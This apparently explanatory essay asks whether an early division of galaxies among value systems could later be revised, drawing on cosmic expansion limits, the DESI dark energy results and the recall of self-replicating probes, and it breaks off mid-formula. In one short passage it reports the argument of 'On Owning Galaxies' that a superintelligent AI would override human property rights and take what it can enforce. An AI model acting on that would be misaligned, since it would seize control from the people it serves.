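# Can an early division of cosmic resources be revised later?

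## What would it mean to revise a division of the cosmos?

A division of the cosmos would settle who controls the stars and galaxies beyond the Solar System, and what they may do with them. No such division exists. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that governments are not yet thinking seriously about how to allocate anything so far away. They expect decisions soon about who may mine asteroids, and those could set precedents for larger claims. A few writers on the long-term future already propose dividing the universe among rival value systems. A value system here means a set of views about what is good, together with the people, institutions or machines that act on it.

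The online essay *Stratified Utopia* makes the most direct proposal, which is to give the region near Earth to "mundane" values like family and worship, and the distant galaxies to "exotic" values like total wellbeing. Someone who wants to raise children, see friends and pray in Jerusalem has little use for a galaxy a billion light years away, but distant galaxies matter a great deal to someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible to exist, wherever and whenever, because they contain nearly all the matter and energy. If mundane values get 1% of the cosmos and exotic values get 99%, each side gets about 99% of what it wants. Trade, bargaining, war or an autocrat with mixed tastes could all lead to such a division, though the essay puts the likelihood of anything like it at only about 5%.

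Another scheme, based on individual claims, comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario that its forecasters offer as a recommendation, not a prediction. Galaxies come up only in an epilogue and a supplement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team feared putting off Washington policymakers by talking about galaxy auctions. According to a critical post, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, people could sell their claims, and the supplement also raises the option of releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

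### Why the first division would be provisional

The main reason to allow revision is ignorance. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) advises assuming that we have almost no idea what the best achievable future looks like, and thinks it would be a great mistake to commit today to one vision of it. *Stratified Utopia* concedes, against its own proposal, that enough reflection might lead people with mundane values to care about distant galaxies too. Anyone who had traded those galaxies away for a guarantee about Earth would then have made a terrible bargain.

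In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill's remedy is to make commitments explicitly temporary. A new law or institution would lapse after some period, perhaps 20 years, unless its members voted to renew it. The period could be measured in computation performed instead of calendar time, which would make sense for a society of fast-thinking machines. The idea of temporary commitments is old, and Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill thinks such commitments suit cases where nobody yet has the wisdom to decide well, such as the use of space resources.

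Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. Intelsat, the multilateral project behind the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating definitive ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the interim status helped bring countries other than the United States into the project.

A provisional allocation is a division of cosmic resources that its makers intend to reopen later. The holder is whoever controls a share in the meantime, and the revising authority is the body or procedure entitled to order a change.

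Waiting would be simpler, and MacAskill favours that as well. He suggests restrictions on claiming offworld resources, possibly taking effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. But everyone who could launch would have to hold back. The Sun alone puts out about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, so a country that didn't wait could outgrow all the others without using force. Provisional allocation looks like the fallback for people who doubt that everyone would keep waiting.

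Staged release falls between waiting and dividing. The critic of *AI 2040* likes it because the organisers can fix the faults of one round before the next, whereas they cannot correct a single grant once they have made it. A commenter replied that people would copy themselves to collect more in later rounds. Later rounds also take nothing back, so they can make up for earlier mistakes only with resources that nobody holds yet.

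The writers who take this question seriously think it could arise much sooner than it might seem, because they expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up research so much that, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, a century of technological progress could fit into a few years. Launching would also take little energy by the standards of such a period. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, arrives in 2040, and only because the American and Chinese governments delay it from 2030. Even if those dates slip, the worry still applies as long as launching becomes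 easy before people have worked out what they want from the places they are launching to.

Some readers doubt that human agreements would still count once superintelligent AI exists. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights always rest on somebody's power to enforce them, and that a superintelligent AI would have more power than any human owner. It gives the example of the Aztecs, whose title to their gold did not stop the Spanish from taking it. Alexander replied in the comments that an AI which follows its developers' published specification might well leave existing legal and economic forms in place, partly because nobody would have time to replace them. The question of revision remains in either case. If *On Owning Galaxies* is right, the strongest AI would impose the first division. If Alexander is right, the first division may be a distribution of wealth that nobody chose as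 a way to divide the cosmos, and people would have good reason to want it reopened.

### Four kinds of revision

Suppose a community holds a galaxy under the first division, and later inquiry supports someone else's claim to it. The revising authority could do what most people would picture, which is to reassign title so that a group with different values takes control and the old holder leaves or submits.

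A revision could also restrict how a community uses its galaxy without taking away any of its stars. For example, it could forbid the community to create minds that suffer. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a way to do this. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, to enforce a short list of common rules at the destination. If people voted to add a prohibition, every nightwatchman would change its policy to match.

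Compensation leaves the disputed galaxy alone altogether. The value system that lost out in the first division receives something else, perhaps a galaxy that nobody has claimed or a share of what the holder produces. (Governments that take land often pay the owner, but that payment goes the other way: it accompanies a transfer of title and softens it for the person giving up the land.)

Finally, the authority could order the holder to undo a use already made. Sometimes this only takes effort, such as dismantling a structure and putting the material back. Often it is impossible, because free energy, the energy that can still do useful work, does not return once used. And if the holder used the resources to bring people into existence, undoing that use would mean ending their lives.

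These remedies place very different demands on a holder, so a promise that a division is "revisable" means little unless it specifies which remedies are allowed. For example, if an authority can add prohibitions but cannot transfer ownership, it could stop an atrocity in a distant galaxy and still be unable to correct a division that gave one side far too much.

### Lock-in, and the objection from history

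*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of human mental work, could make institutions last. It gives the standard definition of lock-in, which differs slightly from the opposite of revisability. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterward, with far fewer possibilities left that have more than a trivial probability.

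MacAskill considers this the best definition he knows of, but he finds the term awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in some of the cases he most wants to capture, the people in power could change course and never do. Lock-in also doesn't require that everything stay the same. If either the United States or China became dominant after superintelligence, its system of government might later change dramatically, but which country had become dominant could still matter for the whole future. He also points out that "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no sharp threshold, so lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. He therefore makes persistent path-dependence his central concept, though he still uses "lock-in" as well. An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if it could easily not have happened, can be expected to last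 for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes the expected value of the future.

A provisional allocation can include a well-drafted review clause and still be locked in, if everyone can foresee that the holders will vote the review down. MacAskill expects the final pattern to follow the original division even if holders sell or give away star systems for a long time. The existence of a revision procedure is therefore little evidence that a division can be revised, unless the outcome depends on what the procedure finds.

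History seems to be evidence against a permanent division of galaxies. Empires have fallen, religions have split, and very little that people arranged in the distant past has stayed as they arranged it. MacAskill replies that a long period of change could still end in a permanent state, just as a roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins and then settles into one slot.

The comparison shows only that past flux does not guarantee future flux. MacAskill's reasons for thinking that history is slowing down come from what has caused the flux so far. Rulers die, they cannot fix the values of their successors, and their institutions drift. An AI system that never ages, and that its operators can check against a stored copy of the original, would have none of these weaknesses. Outside shocks might dwindle too. Inventions would stop upsetting the order once people had discovered nearly everything,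 and rivals would stop upsetting it if one power dominated or if territory were much easier to hold than to conquer (defence dominance).

That argument is reasonable, but it depends on many conditions. Holden Karnofsky relied on the same idea in a series of essays claiming that this may be the most important century in history. In a later post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his own main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to shrink by about a third this century, so most of it would remain.

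The remaining two thirds are only limited reassurance for anyone hoping to revise a division. MacAskill also describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. Similarly, a holder granted a galaxy temporarily can use the term of the grant to prepare to keep it.

### What has to go right

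Ownership of a resource can be transferred only if the resource is still within the recipient's reach, has not been spent, and is given up by its holder, willingly or under pressure. Failing any one of these conditions prevents the transfer, so the losses from the three conditions compound.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Value systems A and B each hold 50 units of resources. Later inquiry concludes that A should have had 80 and B 20, so B owes A 30 units. Suppose that 90% of those 30 units are still within reach, which leaves 27. Suppose that B has not yet spent 80% of the 27, which leaves 21.6. If B surrenders a quarter of that, 5.4 units move:

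30 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 5.4

A ends up with control of 55.4 units instead of 80, so the revision achieves only 18% of the intended change. On these figures, B's reluctance is the main cause of the shortfall. Perfect reach would raise the transfer only to 6 units and perfect thrift to 6.75, while full compliance would raise it to 21.6.

The multiplication rests on several assumptions. One is that each percentage is a share of what survived the previous step. Others are that every unit is equally valuable and that a single review takes place on one date, although reach and unspent stock both shrink during the inquiry. A further assumption is that B owes 30 particular units. If B could hand over any units it holds, the physical losses would not limit the transfer, because 36 of its 50 units would still be reachable and unspent, more than the 30 it owes. "A quarter" could also mean either that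 the holder hands over a quarter of what remains or that there is a one-in-four chance it hands over everything. The average is 5.4 units both ways, but in the second case A receives either 21.6 units or nothing.

The percentages may not be independent either. A holder who expects to lose a resource has a reason to use it early, and a distant holder may find it easier to refuse to give it up.

These percentages are lower partly for physical reasons. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, probes may be impossible to call back, and used energy can't be recovered. Some of the causes are institutional, as when provisional claims come to be treated as property, review dates pass without a review, or AI-enforced agreements keep the original terms in place. Others are political, because by the time an authority orders a revision, the territory may have inhabitants who regard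 it as home and a holder strong enough to ignore the order.

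## How long do distant galaxies stay within reach of a decision?

A revising authority can change what happens in a distant galaxy only if it can still get a ship, or at least a message, there. Because the universe is expanding, a message that leaves too late never arrives.

### Why light runs out of reach

Distant galaxies move apart because the space between them stretches, like marks on a rubber band when someone pulls it. A galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. In 1998 two teams found that this expansion is speeding up, although astronomers had long expected gravity to slow it. Astronomers call the unknown cause dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology, its density never changes, and the expansion gradually approaches a steady rate at which all large distances double every 12 billion years.

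A message's progress is easiest to follow on a map of the galaxies as they stand today. The map stays fixed while space expands, so the message moves across it more and more slowly. For simplicity, this example assumes that distances already double every 12 billion years. In its first 12 billion years, a message moving at the speed of light crosses about 8.7 billion light years of the map. In the next 12 billion years it crosses half as much, 4.3 billion, then 2.2 billion, and so on. However long the message travels, these steps never add up to more than about 17.3 billion light years.

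The general formula is

r = c × ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of space at time t compared with its size today. As *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) notes, such a limit exists only in an accelerating universe. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out the sum using the measured amounts of matter and dark energy, and gets 16.5 billion light years. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. Ord calls the region inside it the affectable universe, since nothing that leaves Earth now can ever affect anything outside.

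The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can currently observe. The count is rough, because astronomers may have missed many small, faint galaxies. Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away recede faster than light, but a signal can still catch some of them, because the expanding space behind the signal also carries it away from Earth. The event horizon is therefore farther away than this distance, though people often confuse the two.

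### What waiting costs

On the map, the event horizon is closing in by about one light year per year. Ord calculates that about three galaxies slip out of reach each year, or one part in five billion of the total volume. Over periods that are short by cosmic standards, the yearly loss simply multiplies:

| Delay before launch | Share lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | about 300 |
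| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | about 3 million |

The share of galaxies lost reaches 1% after 50 million years and about 20% after a billion. Losing a tenth of the galaxies, as value systems A and B did in the invented example, would take roughly half a billion years.

Ord concludes that the expansion of the universe gives little reason to rush. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made ships faster, disaster less likely or the eventual use of each galaxy better by just one part in five billion. A century spent debating how to divide the cosmos would therefore only have to improve the division by one part in 50 million. This calculation leaves out the energy that stars radiate unused in the meantime, and it assumes that nobody else launches during the delay.

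But the losses would be uneven, because the most distant galaxies move out of reach first. *Stratified Utopia* proposes giving distant galaxies to exotic values, so nearly all of the loss would come from the share set aside for those values. A holder whose whole grant lay within a million light years of the horizon would lose all of it in a million years, while the reachable total shrank by only 0.02%.

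If a ship averages some fraction of the speed of light, its maximum range is the same fraction of 16.5 billion light years, and the volume within range is proportional to the cube of that fraction. At 10% of the speed of light, a ship can reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at the speed of light. It also needs thrust to maintain its speed, because expansion slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. However, Ord finds that delay reduces the amount of reachable matter by a similar percentage at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards.

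### An order, an answer and an appeal

An order from the authority on Earth only has to travel one way. If it is sent today at the speed of light, it will eventually arrive as long as the galaxy is now within 16.5 billion light years. A ship has a shorter range because it travels more slowly than light.

A reply has to cross the same distance back, and it starts later, when less of the universe is reachable. The message's outward trip uses up part of the 16.5 billion light years that a signal sent today can cover. If the galaxy is 6 billion light years away, 10.5 billion are left for the reply, which is enough. If it is 10 billion light years away, only 6.5 billion are left, and the reply never reaches Earth. The limit is therefore half the radius, about 8.2 billion light years, and Ord estimates that about 2 billion galaxies lie within it. A region with half the radius has an eighth of the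 volume, so for roughly seven-eighths of the affectable universe, the authority could issue an order but never learn whether it was obeyed.

Settling a galaxy and hearing back is even harder with a slow ship, because the distance a signal can still cover keeps shrinking during the voyage. A ship that averages half the speed of light can reach galaxies up to 8.2 billion light years away, but its report will get home only from those within 5.5 billion. At any speed, a ship can settle some galaxies that are too far away for a report to get home.

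Fair procedures usually need more than one exchange, and each added exchange shrinks the region an authority can govern. Suppose settlers travel at almost the speed of light, report what they found, and then receive a ruling based on their report. That takes three crossings, so it works only within a third of the radius, which contains about one in 27 of the reachable galaxies. If the settlers can also appeal and receive a decision, the process takes five crossings and the share falls to about one in 125.

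Any single galaxy also loses the ability to answer Earth before it passes out of reach. With Ord's values for matter and dark energy, a question sent to a galaxy now 6 billion light years away could get an answer if it left Earth within about the next 5 billion years, while an order could arrive if it left within about the next 17 billion. Orders sent in the 12 billion years between those dates would arrive, but no reply to them would ever reach Earth. The gap is about the same for other galaxies that can still answer today, because a question and its answer together travel twice as far as an order, and the distance a signal can still cover, measured in today's distances, halves roughly every 12 billion years.

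Plans that rely on these limits need a wide margin. A signal sent to a galaxy near the horizon takes an extremely long time to arrive and weakens on the way. Earth's television broadcasts are already travelling there, but Ord suspects that nobody could detect them on arrival. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe. An order to stop a probe would also have to overtake it.

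Governing regionally instead of running everything from Earth could avoid some of this. Ord expects that neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before expansion separated them. Regional authorities could go on reviewing a division long after Earth could no longer take part. But two regions might revise the same agreement in incompatible ways, with no court close enough to both to settle the dispute.

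### Galaxies that stay together

Cosmic expansion does not pull apart objects that gravity holds firmly together. Ord compares them to two weights joined by a strong spring on a rubber sheet, which stay about the same distance apart while the sheet stretches beneath them. The Milky Way belongs to one such group, the Local Group, which has 55 members, including Andromeda.

Nagamine and Loeb simulated the future of our cosmic neighbourhood in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, assuming that dark energy stays constant. In their simulation, expansion carries the Local Group away from the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies. Andromeda and the Milky Way merge, and the merged galaxy is eventually the only massive one left within our event horizon.

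Ord estimates that the Local Group will be cut off in about 150 billion years, while earlier calculations gave 100 billion and 175 billion. Most galaxies will be out of reach well before then. According to *The expanding universe* (2017), by the time the universe is 100 billion years old, everything that is now at least 92 million light years away will be beyond the horizon. Other groups will become isolated at about the same time as the Local Group, and after that no group will be able to affect another.

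So it matters how resources are first divided. Suppose two value systems divide a thousand galaxy groups between them. If each takes 500 whole groups, isolation makes the division final. If each takes half of every group, an authority within a group can still move resources from one to the other. But they also remain close enough to fight, whereas isolation would at least stop a war or a dangerous ideology from spreading.

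Much of the future's activity may come after that point. Ord notes that erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation that waited for the universe to cool might do far more computing and support far more lives. He adds that other researchers have questioned this reasoning. If it holds, most of what people wanted their galaxies for would happen after outsiders could no longer intervene.

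The inhabitants might be unable to check what their ancestors had agreed. *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (2007) describes observers in the far future who can see only one galaxy and have no observational evidence that the universe is expanding. They would know about the other holders only from old records.

### How far can a government stretch?

Well inside the event horizon, light's travel time limits government long before the expansion of the universe does. Waiting a million years would put only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, but at the end of that wait, a message sent to Andromeda today would still be about 1.5 million years from arriving.

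Within the Solar System, ordinary government could work. Light takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and about 4 hours to reach Neptune. Members of a parliament could not hold a live debate across those distances, but they could circulate proposals and count votes within a day. Local officials would have to handle emergencies. But to a society of digital minds that thought a thousand times faster than humans, an exchange of messages with Neptune would seem to take most of a year.

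The nearest star is just over 4 light years away, so a question and its answer take more than 8 years. If commitments lapsed after 20 years unless members renewed them, as MacAskill suggests, only settlers within 10 light years, a handful of star systems, could hear a proposal and reply within one term. Beyond that distance, a central government would have to give its governors wide powers and judge their conduct afterwards. Britain had a mild version of this problem in India before the telegraph, when letters took months and officials could begin a war before London could object.

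The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. Sending a message from Earth to the galaxy's far side and getting a reply would take around 150,000 years, which is too long for any election or court case. A central authority could still issue a constitution and amend it very occasionally, leaving local bodies to interpret the text. It would have to set the date of each amendment far in advance. Otherwise a change in ownership would take effect near Earth tens of thousands of years before distant holders heard of it, and people in different places would unknowingly follow different laws.

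Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so an exchange of messages with it would take 5 million years, longer than the genus *Homo* has existed. Any shared arrangement at that distance would look more like a treaty between separate civilisations than a government. The only common rules that could apply from the beginning would be those the settlers took with them, such as the ones a nightwatchman would carry. If people on Earth voted to add a prohibition, the nightwatchmen in Andromeda would keep enforcing the old list for 2.5 million years, until the news arrived.

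### If dark energy is fading

Ord's distances depend on dark energy staying constant, which has looked less certain since 2025. This is mainly because of results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a particular distance apart. Astronomers use that spacing as a ruler, measuring its apparent size at different distances to work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times.

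*DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, March 2025) reports measurements from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. Constant dark energy fits the DESI data well on their own, but less well when they are combined with data from the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. The combined data favour dark energy that changes over time, at 3.1 sigma. Adding supernovae, exploding stars that astronomers use to measure distance, gives 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the supernova catalogue.

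Sigma measures how surprising a result would be if nothing unusual were going on. Chance alone produces a deviation of 3 sigma or more about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5 sigma, or about one in 1.7 million, before they call something a discovery. These odds cover only random error, so a fault in the calibration can make a result look much stronger than it is.

That seems to have happened with the 4.2 sigma result. A team from another project, the Dark Energy Survey, recalibrated the supernovae behind it. *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025) reports that the significance fell to 3.2 sigma, equivalent to odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. That is a weak preference by the usual standards.

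Results from 2026 have mostly stayed near that level. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) combines 2,884 supernovae with the other evidence and finds 3.1 or 3.3 sigma, depending on the statistical method, though its Bayesian comparison again shows only a weak preference. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas for how dark energy might change and three supernova catalogues, finding between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) leaves out the microwave background and finds 2.3 sigma from the full Dark Energy Survey and DESI. These studies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

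Experts disagree about whether dark energy is changing. Electrons scattered some of the microwave background's light on its way to us. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) shows that if they scattered more of it than cosmologists usually assume, the microwave background and DESI data together give no evidence that dark energy is changing. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, who is very convinced by the DESI result, and the cosmologist George Efstathiou, who is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted it.

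Even if dark energy is weakening, the horizon need not disappear. Schilling compares the universe to a racing car that keeps gaining speed, but more slowly, as its driver eases off the accelerator. Whether the horizon remains depends on how much dark energy weakens. Physicists describe dark energy by a number called w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord explains that if w ends up between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite.

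If w rises above −1/3 and stays there, expansion stops accelerating. On a map that expands with the universe, the distance a message covers each year then shrinks so slowly that the total has no limit. Given enough time, a message could reach any galaxy and an answer could return, so every galaxy would stay within reach of a review. But a review might achieve little by then. Ord warns that most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived, and that other civilisations would probably hold some of the territory.

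Dark energy could also weaken so much that expansion reverses. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) examines a model in which dark energy comes from a field that slowly loses energy. If the lowest energy the field can reach is negative, the universe eventually stops expanding and collapses. Given the data and starting assumptions, the calculated probability that this minimum is negative is 93.8%.

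That figure is a weak basis for predicting a collapse because it applies only if the model is right, and the version that best fits the data is among the 6.2% in which the bottom is above zero. That version also needs the field to start from an extremely precise position, which nobody has explained. Gialamas gives no date for a collapse. If one did come, galaxies would draw closer together again, but every holder would face the same final deadline, and any order or reply would have to arrive before it.

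Waiting a century still loses little in all of these cases, unless the end is far closer than anyone has suggested. In the long run, holders might have 150 billion years to revise a division between galaxy groups, no deadline, or a deadline that all the groups share. DESI has finished its original five-year survey, and Berkeley Lab (2026) expects the first dark energy results from the complete data in 2027. Those results could show whether dark energy has weakened up to now, but physicists would also need to know what dark energy is to predict what it will do over the next 100 billion years.

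## Can self-replicating probes be recalled after launch?

Plans for settling other galaxies usually rely on self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material at their destination. Only one small machine has to arrive safely in each galaxy, because it can build everything else there. If people launched such probes and changed their minds about the division a century later, they would have to send a recall order, a message telling the probes to stop, wait or hand over what they hold.

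### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy within range. They wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is even stranger than it looks, so they tried to use only technology that known physics allows and humans could plausibly build.

Their plan starts with robots taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up and takes about 31 years. The swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into usable power. Launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnetic fields, transfer half of that power to the probes.

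The replicator, the part of a probe that makes copies, would weigh 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Nobody knows how to build one. Armstrong and Sandberg point to the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The rest of the probe would be mostly a rocket for braking, whose size depends heavily on the fuel and the speed.

| Braking method | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies targeted | Probes per galaxy | Sunlight needed |
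|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

Probes without rockets would rely on cosmic expansion to slow them down, so they suit only very distant galaxies. Spare probes would replace those lost in collisions with dust. After landing, a replicator would take a planet apart, build another swarm and send probes to all the stars in its galaxy at almost the same time. Two or three generations of copying would be enough to reach nearly every star.

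Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, as in a detailed design from 1980, the launches would use between 754 and 11,400 years of sunlight, so people would have time to change their minds before most of the probes had left.

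### When an order overtakes a probe

Suppose a probe leaves at speed v, and the revising authority sends a recall order at the speed of light T years later. After t years the probe has travelled a distance vt and the order has travelled c(t − T). The order catches up when these distances are equal, which happens at

t = T / (1 − v/c)

A recall order sent 100 years after launch takes another 100 years to reach a probe travelling at half the speed of light. If the probe travels at 99% of the speed of light, the order reaches it 10,000 years after launch, when the probe is 9,900 light years away.

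A recall order must arrive before the probe reaches its destination and starts copying. If the destination is D light years away and the probe travels at speed v, the authority has D × (c/v − 1) years after launch to send the order, where c is the speed of light. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the general condition for a fast ship to arrive before a slower one that left earlier, and a recall order is the case where the later traveller moves at the speed of light.

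| Destination | Probe at 50% of light speed | Probe at 99% | Probe at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4 years | 2 weeks | 1.5 days |
| Star 50,000 light years away | 50,000 years | 505 years | 50 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |

These deadlines ignore cosmic expansion, which slows coasting probes and so would give the authority more time for distant galaxies.

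So probes can still be recalled after launch, provided that they receive and obey the order. Recall becomes impossible first for probes sent to the nearest stars, whereas cosmic expansion puts the most distant galaxies out of reach first. If an authority took a century to reconsider a launch at 99% of the speed of light, its order would come too late for every star within 9,900 light years, but could still stop the probes heading for the far side of the Milky Way and for every other large galaxy.

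A recalled probe could not return, because it carries only enough fuel to stop once. It could either fly past its target and drift forever or land without making copies. Landing would usually be better, since a later order could start the copying.

A probe might have difficulty receiving a recall order in flight. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, probes fold to a cross-section of one square centimetre during the flight to avoid dust, which leaves no room for a large antenna. At 99% of the speed of light, the probe's motion away from Earth would also cut the signal's intensity to about 1/200. A probe could land, build a receiver and listen for an order before making any copies, but the authority would have to keep repeating the order, because a single early message would have passed before the receiver was built.

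Extra equipment would be a small burden for anyone who wasn't racing. In the fusion design, each gram added to the replicator adds about 450 kg to the launch mass, mostly fuel. Even so, adding a gram to every probe would raise the energy needed for the whole project by only about 3%, or 12 minutes of sunlight.

If the probes do not respond to recall signals, only something faster can stop them. A ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light could leave almost 49,500 years after a probe travelling at 50% and still reach a star 50,000 light years away first. If the probe were travelling at 99%, a ship at 99.9% would have to leave within 455 years of the probe's launch. In either case, the ship would then have to prevent the probe from taking the star when it arrived.

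Some people may want their probes to be impossible to recall. Armstrong and Sandberg describe groups that flee towards the edge of the reachable universe so fast that, by the time anyone works out their direction, nobody can catch them. They suggest that a dominant power could prevent this by getting there first and leaving "police probes" across most of the universe. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, likewise see mass expansion as a way to prevent escape. An authority that wanted to keep the division open to revision might therefore have to colonise nearly all of the reachable universe itself.

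### Copies and copying errors

While the probes are in flight, a recall order for one galaxy has to reach between 2 and 40 of them. Sandberg estimates that a replicator needs about 40 years to put local resources to use. It could then send a probe to every star in its galaxy, and the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. If each probe had a one in a billion chance of ignoring the order, around 250 would carry on, and any one of them could start settling the galaxy again.

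Copying can also damage the equipment that receives and carries out orders. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that hardware can deteriorate even when the software stays perfect, because an inaccurate machine builds a slightly worse copy. In his toy model, each generation works 5% less well than the one before, and probes can no longer copy themselves once their performance falls to 10%, which happens after 45 generations. If stars are 5 light years apart, settlement stops 225 light years from home.

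Kowald thinks builders would accept this, since they would want quick results and care little about what happened thousands of years later. But Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations. After three, the probes in Kowald's model would still work at 86% of their original performance, so the errors would not stop settlement.

Errors in the probes might prevent a recall. A probe whose copying machinery breaks leaves no descendants, but one whose receiver breaks keeps making copies that also cannot receive orders. A recall order would then make matters worse, because the working probes would stop and leave the territory to the ones that cannot receive it.

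In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutant line might turn all the matter in the galaxy into copies of itself. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that this fear is exaggerated. Engineers could design probes so that a copy with an error never starts up, and computers already copy enormous amounts of data with almost no undetected mistakes. Wiley also compares copying probes to cell division. Filling a galaxy requires making about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer.

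Wiley's comparison covers only one galaxy. A person has about a one in three chance of getting cancer. If the risk of runaway probes in each galaxy were a hundred-thousandth of that, a launch to 4.1 billion galaxies would produce them in roughly 14,000. Wiley expects engineers to do far better than biology, which they would need to do to prevent runaway probes on this scale.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes several layers of error correction and a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how often a normal human cell can divide. A cap would be useful for revision because it stops the copying without any message from home. A cap of three generations would still let Armstrong and Sandberg's probes reach nearly every star. But the cap works only if the probes copy the generation counter correctly.

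Self-replicating probes that escaped control would be hard to hunt down. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) mentions an old suggestion that some civilisations might build probes to prey on other probes. Wiley argues that these predators could not wipe out probes spreading outwards at top speed, because the predators would also have to stop and copy themselves.

### Racing probes that cannot be recalled

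*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts that advanced AI would copy its machines slowly and in a way that others could audit, because it would see uncontrolled replication as a major risk. That seems reasonable for a civilisation without rivals, but if there are rivals, a probe that stops when told to may lose its star to one that keeps going.

The economist Robin Hanson models such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists send out "seeds", and whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it, since nobody can enforce property rights there. Each colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds, many of which are destroyed on the way. The colonists start with varied values, and each colony decides for itself how to expand.

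How fast a line of colonies advances depends on both its flight speed and how long it stays at each stop. Suppose two groups make hops of 100 light years at 90% of the speed of light, but the first spends 100 years growing at each stop and the second only 10. The first group advances at an average of 47% of the speed of light and the second at 83%. The second group therefore covers 10,000 light years about 9,000 years sooner and gets first choice of everything on the way.

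The hasty group pays for its speed in lost seeds. If more than one seed from each colony survives on average, the group has a surplus, and it can use that surplus to go faster, by launching sooner with fewer seeds or by making longer and more dangerous flights. Some group will do this and pull ahead. In Hanson's notation, the leading edge settles on the strategy that makes

x / T as large as possible, subject to N / A ≥ 1

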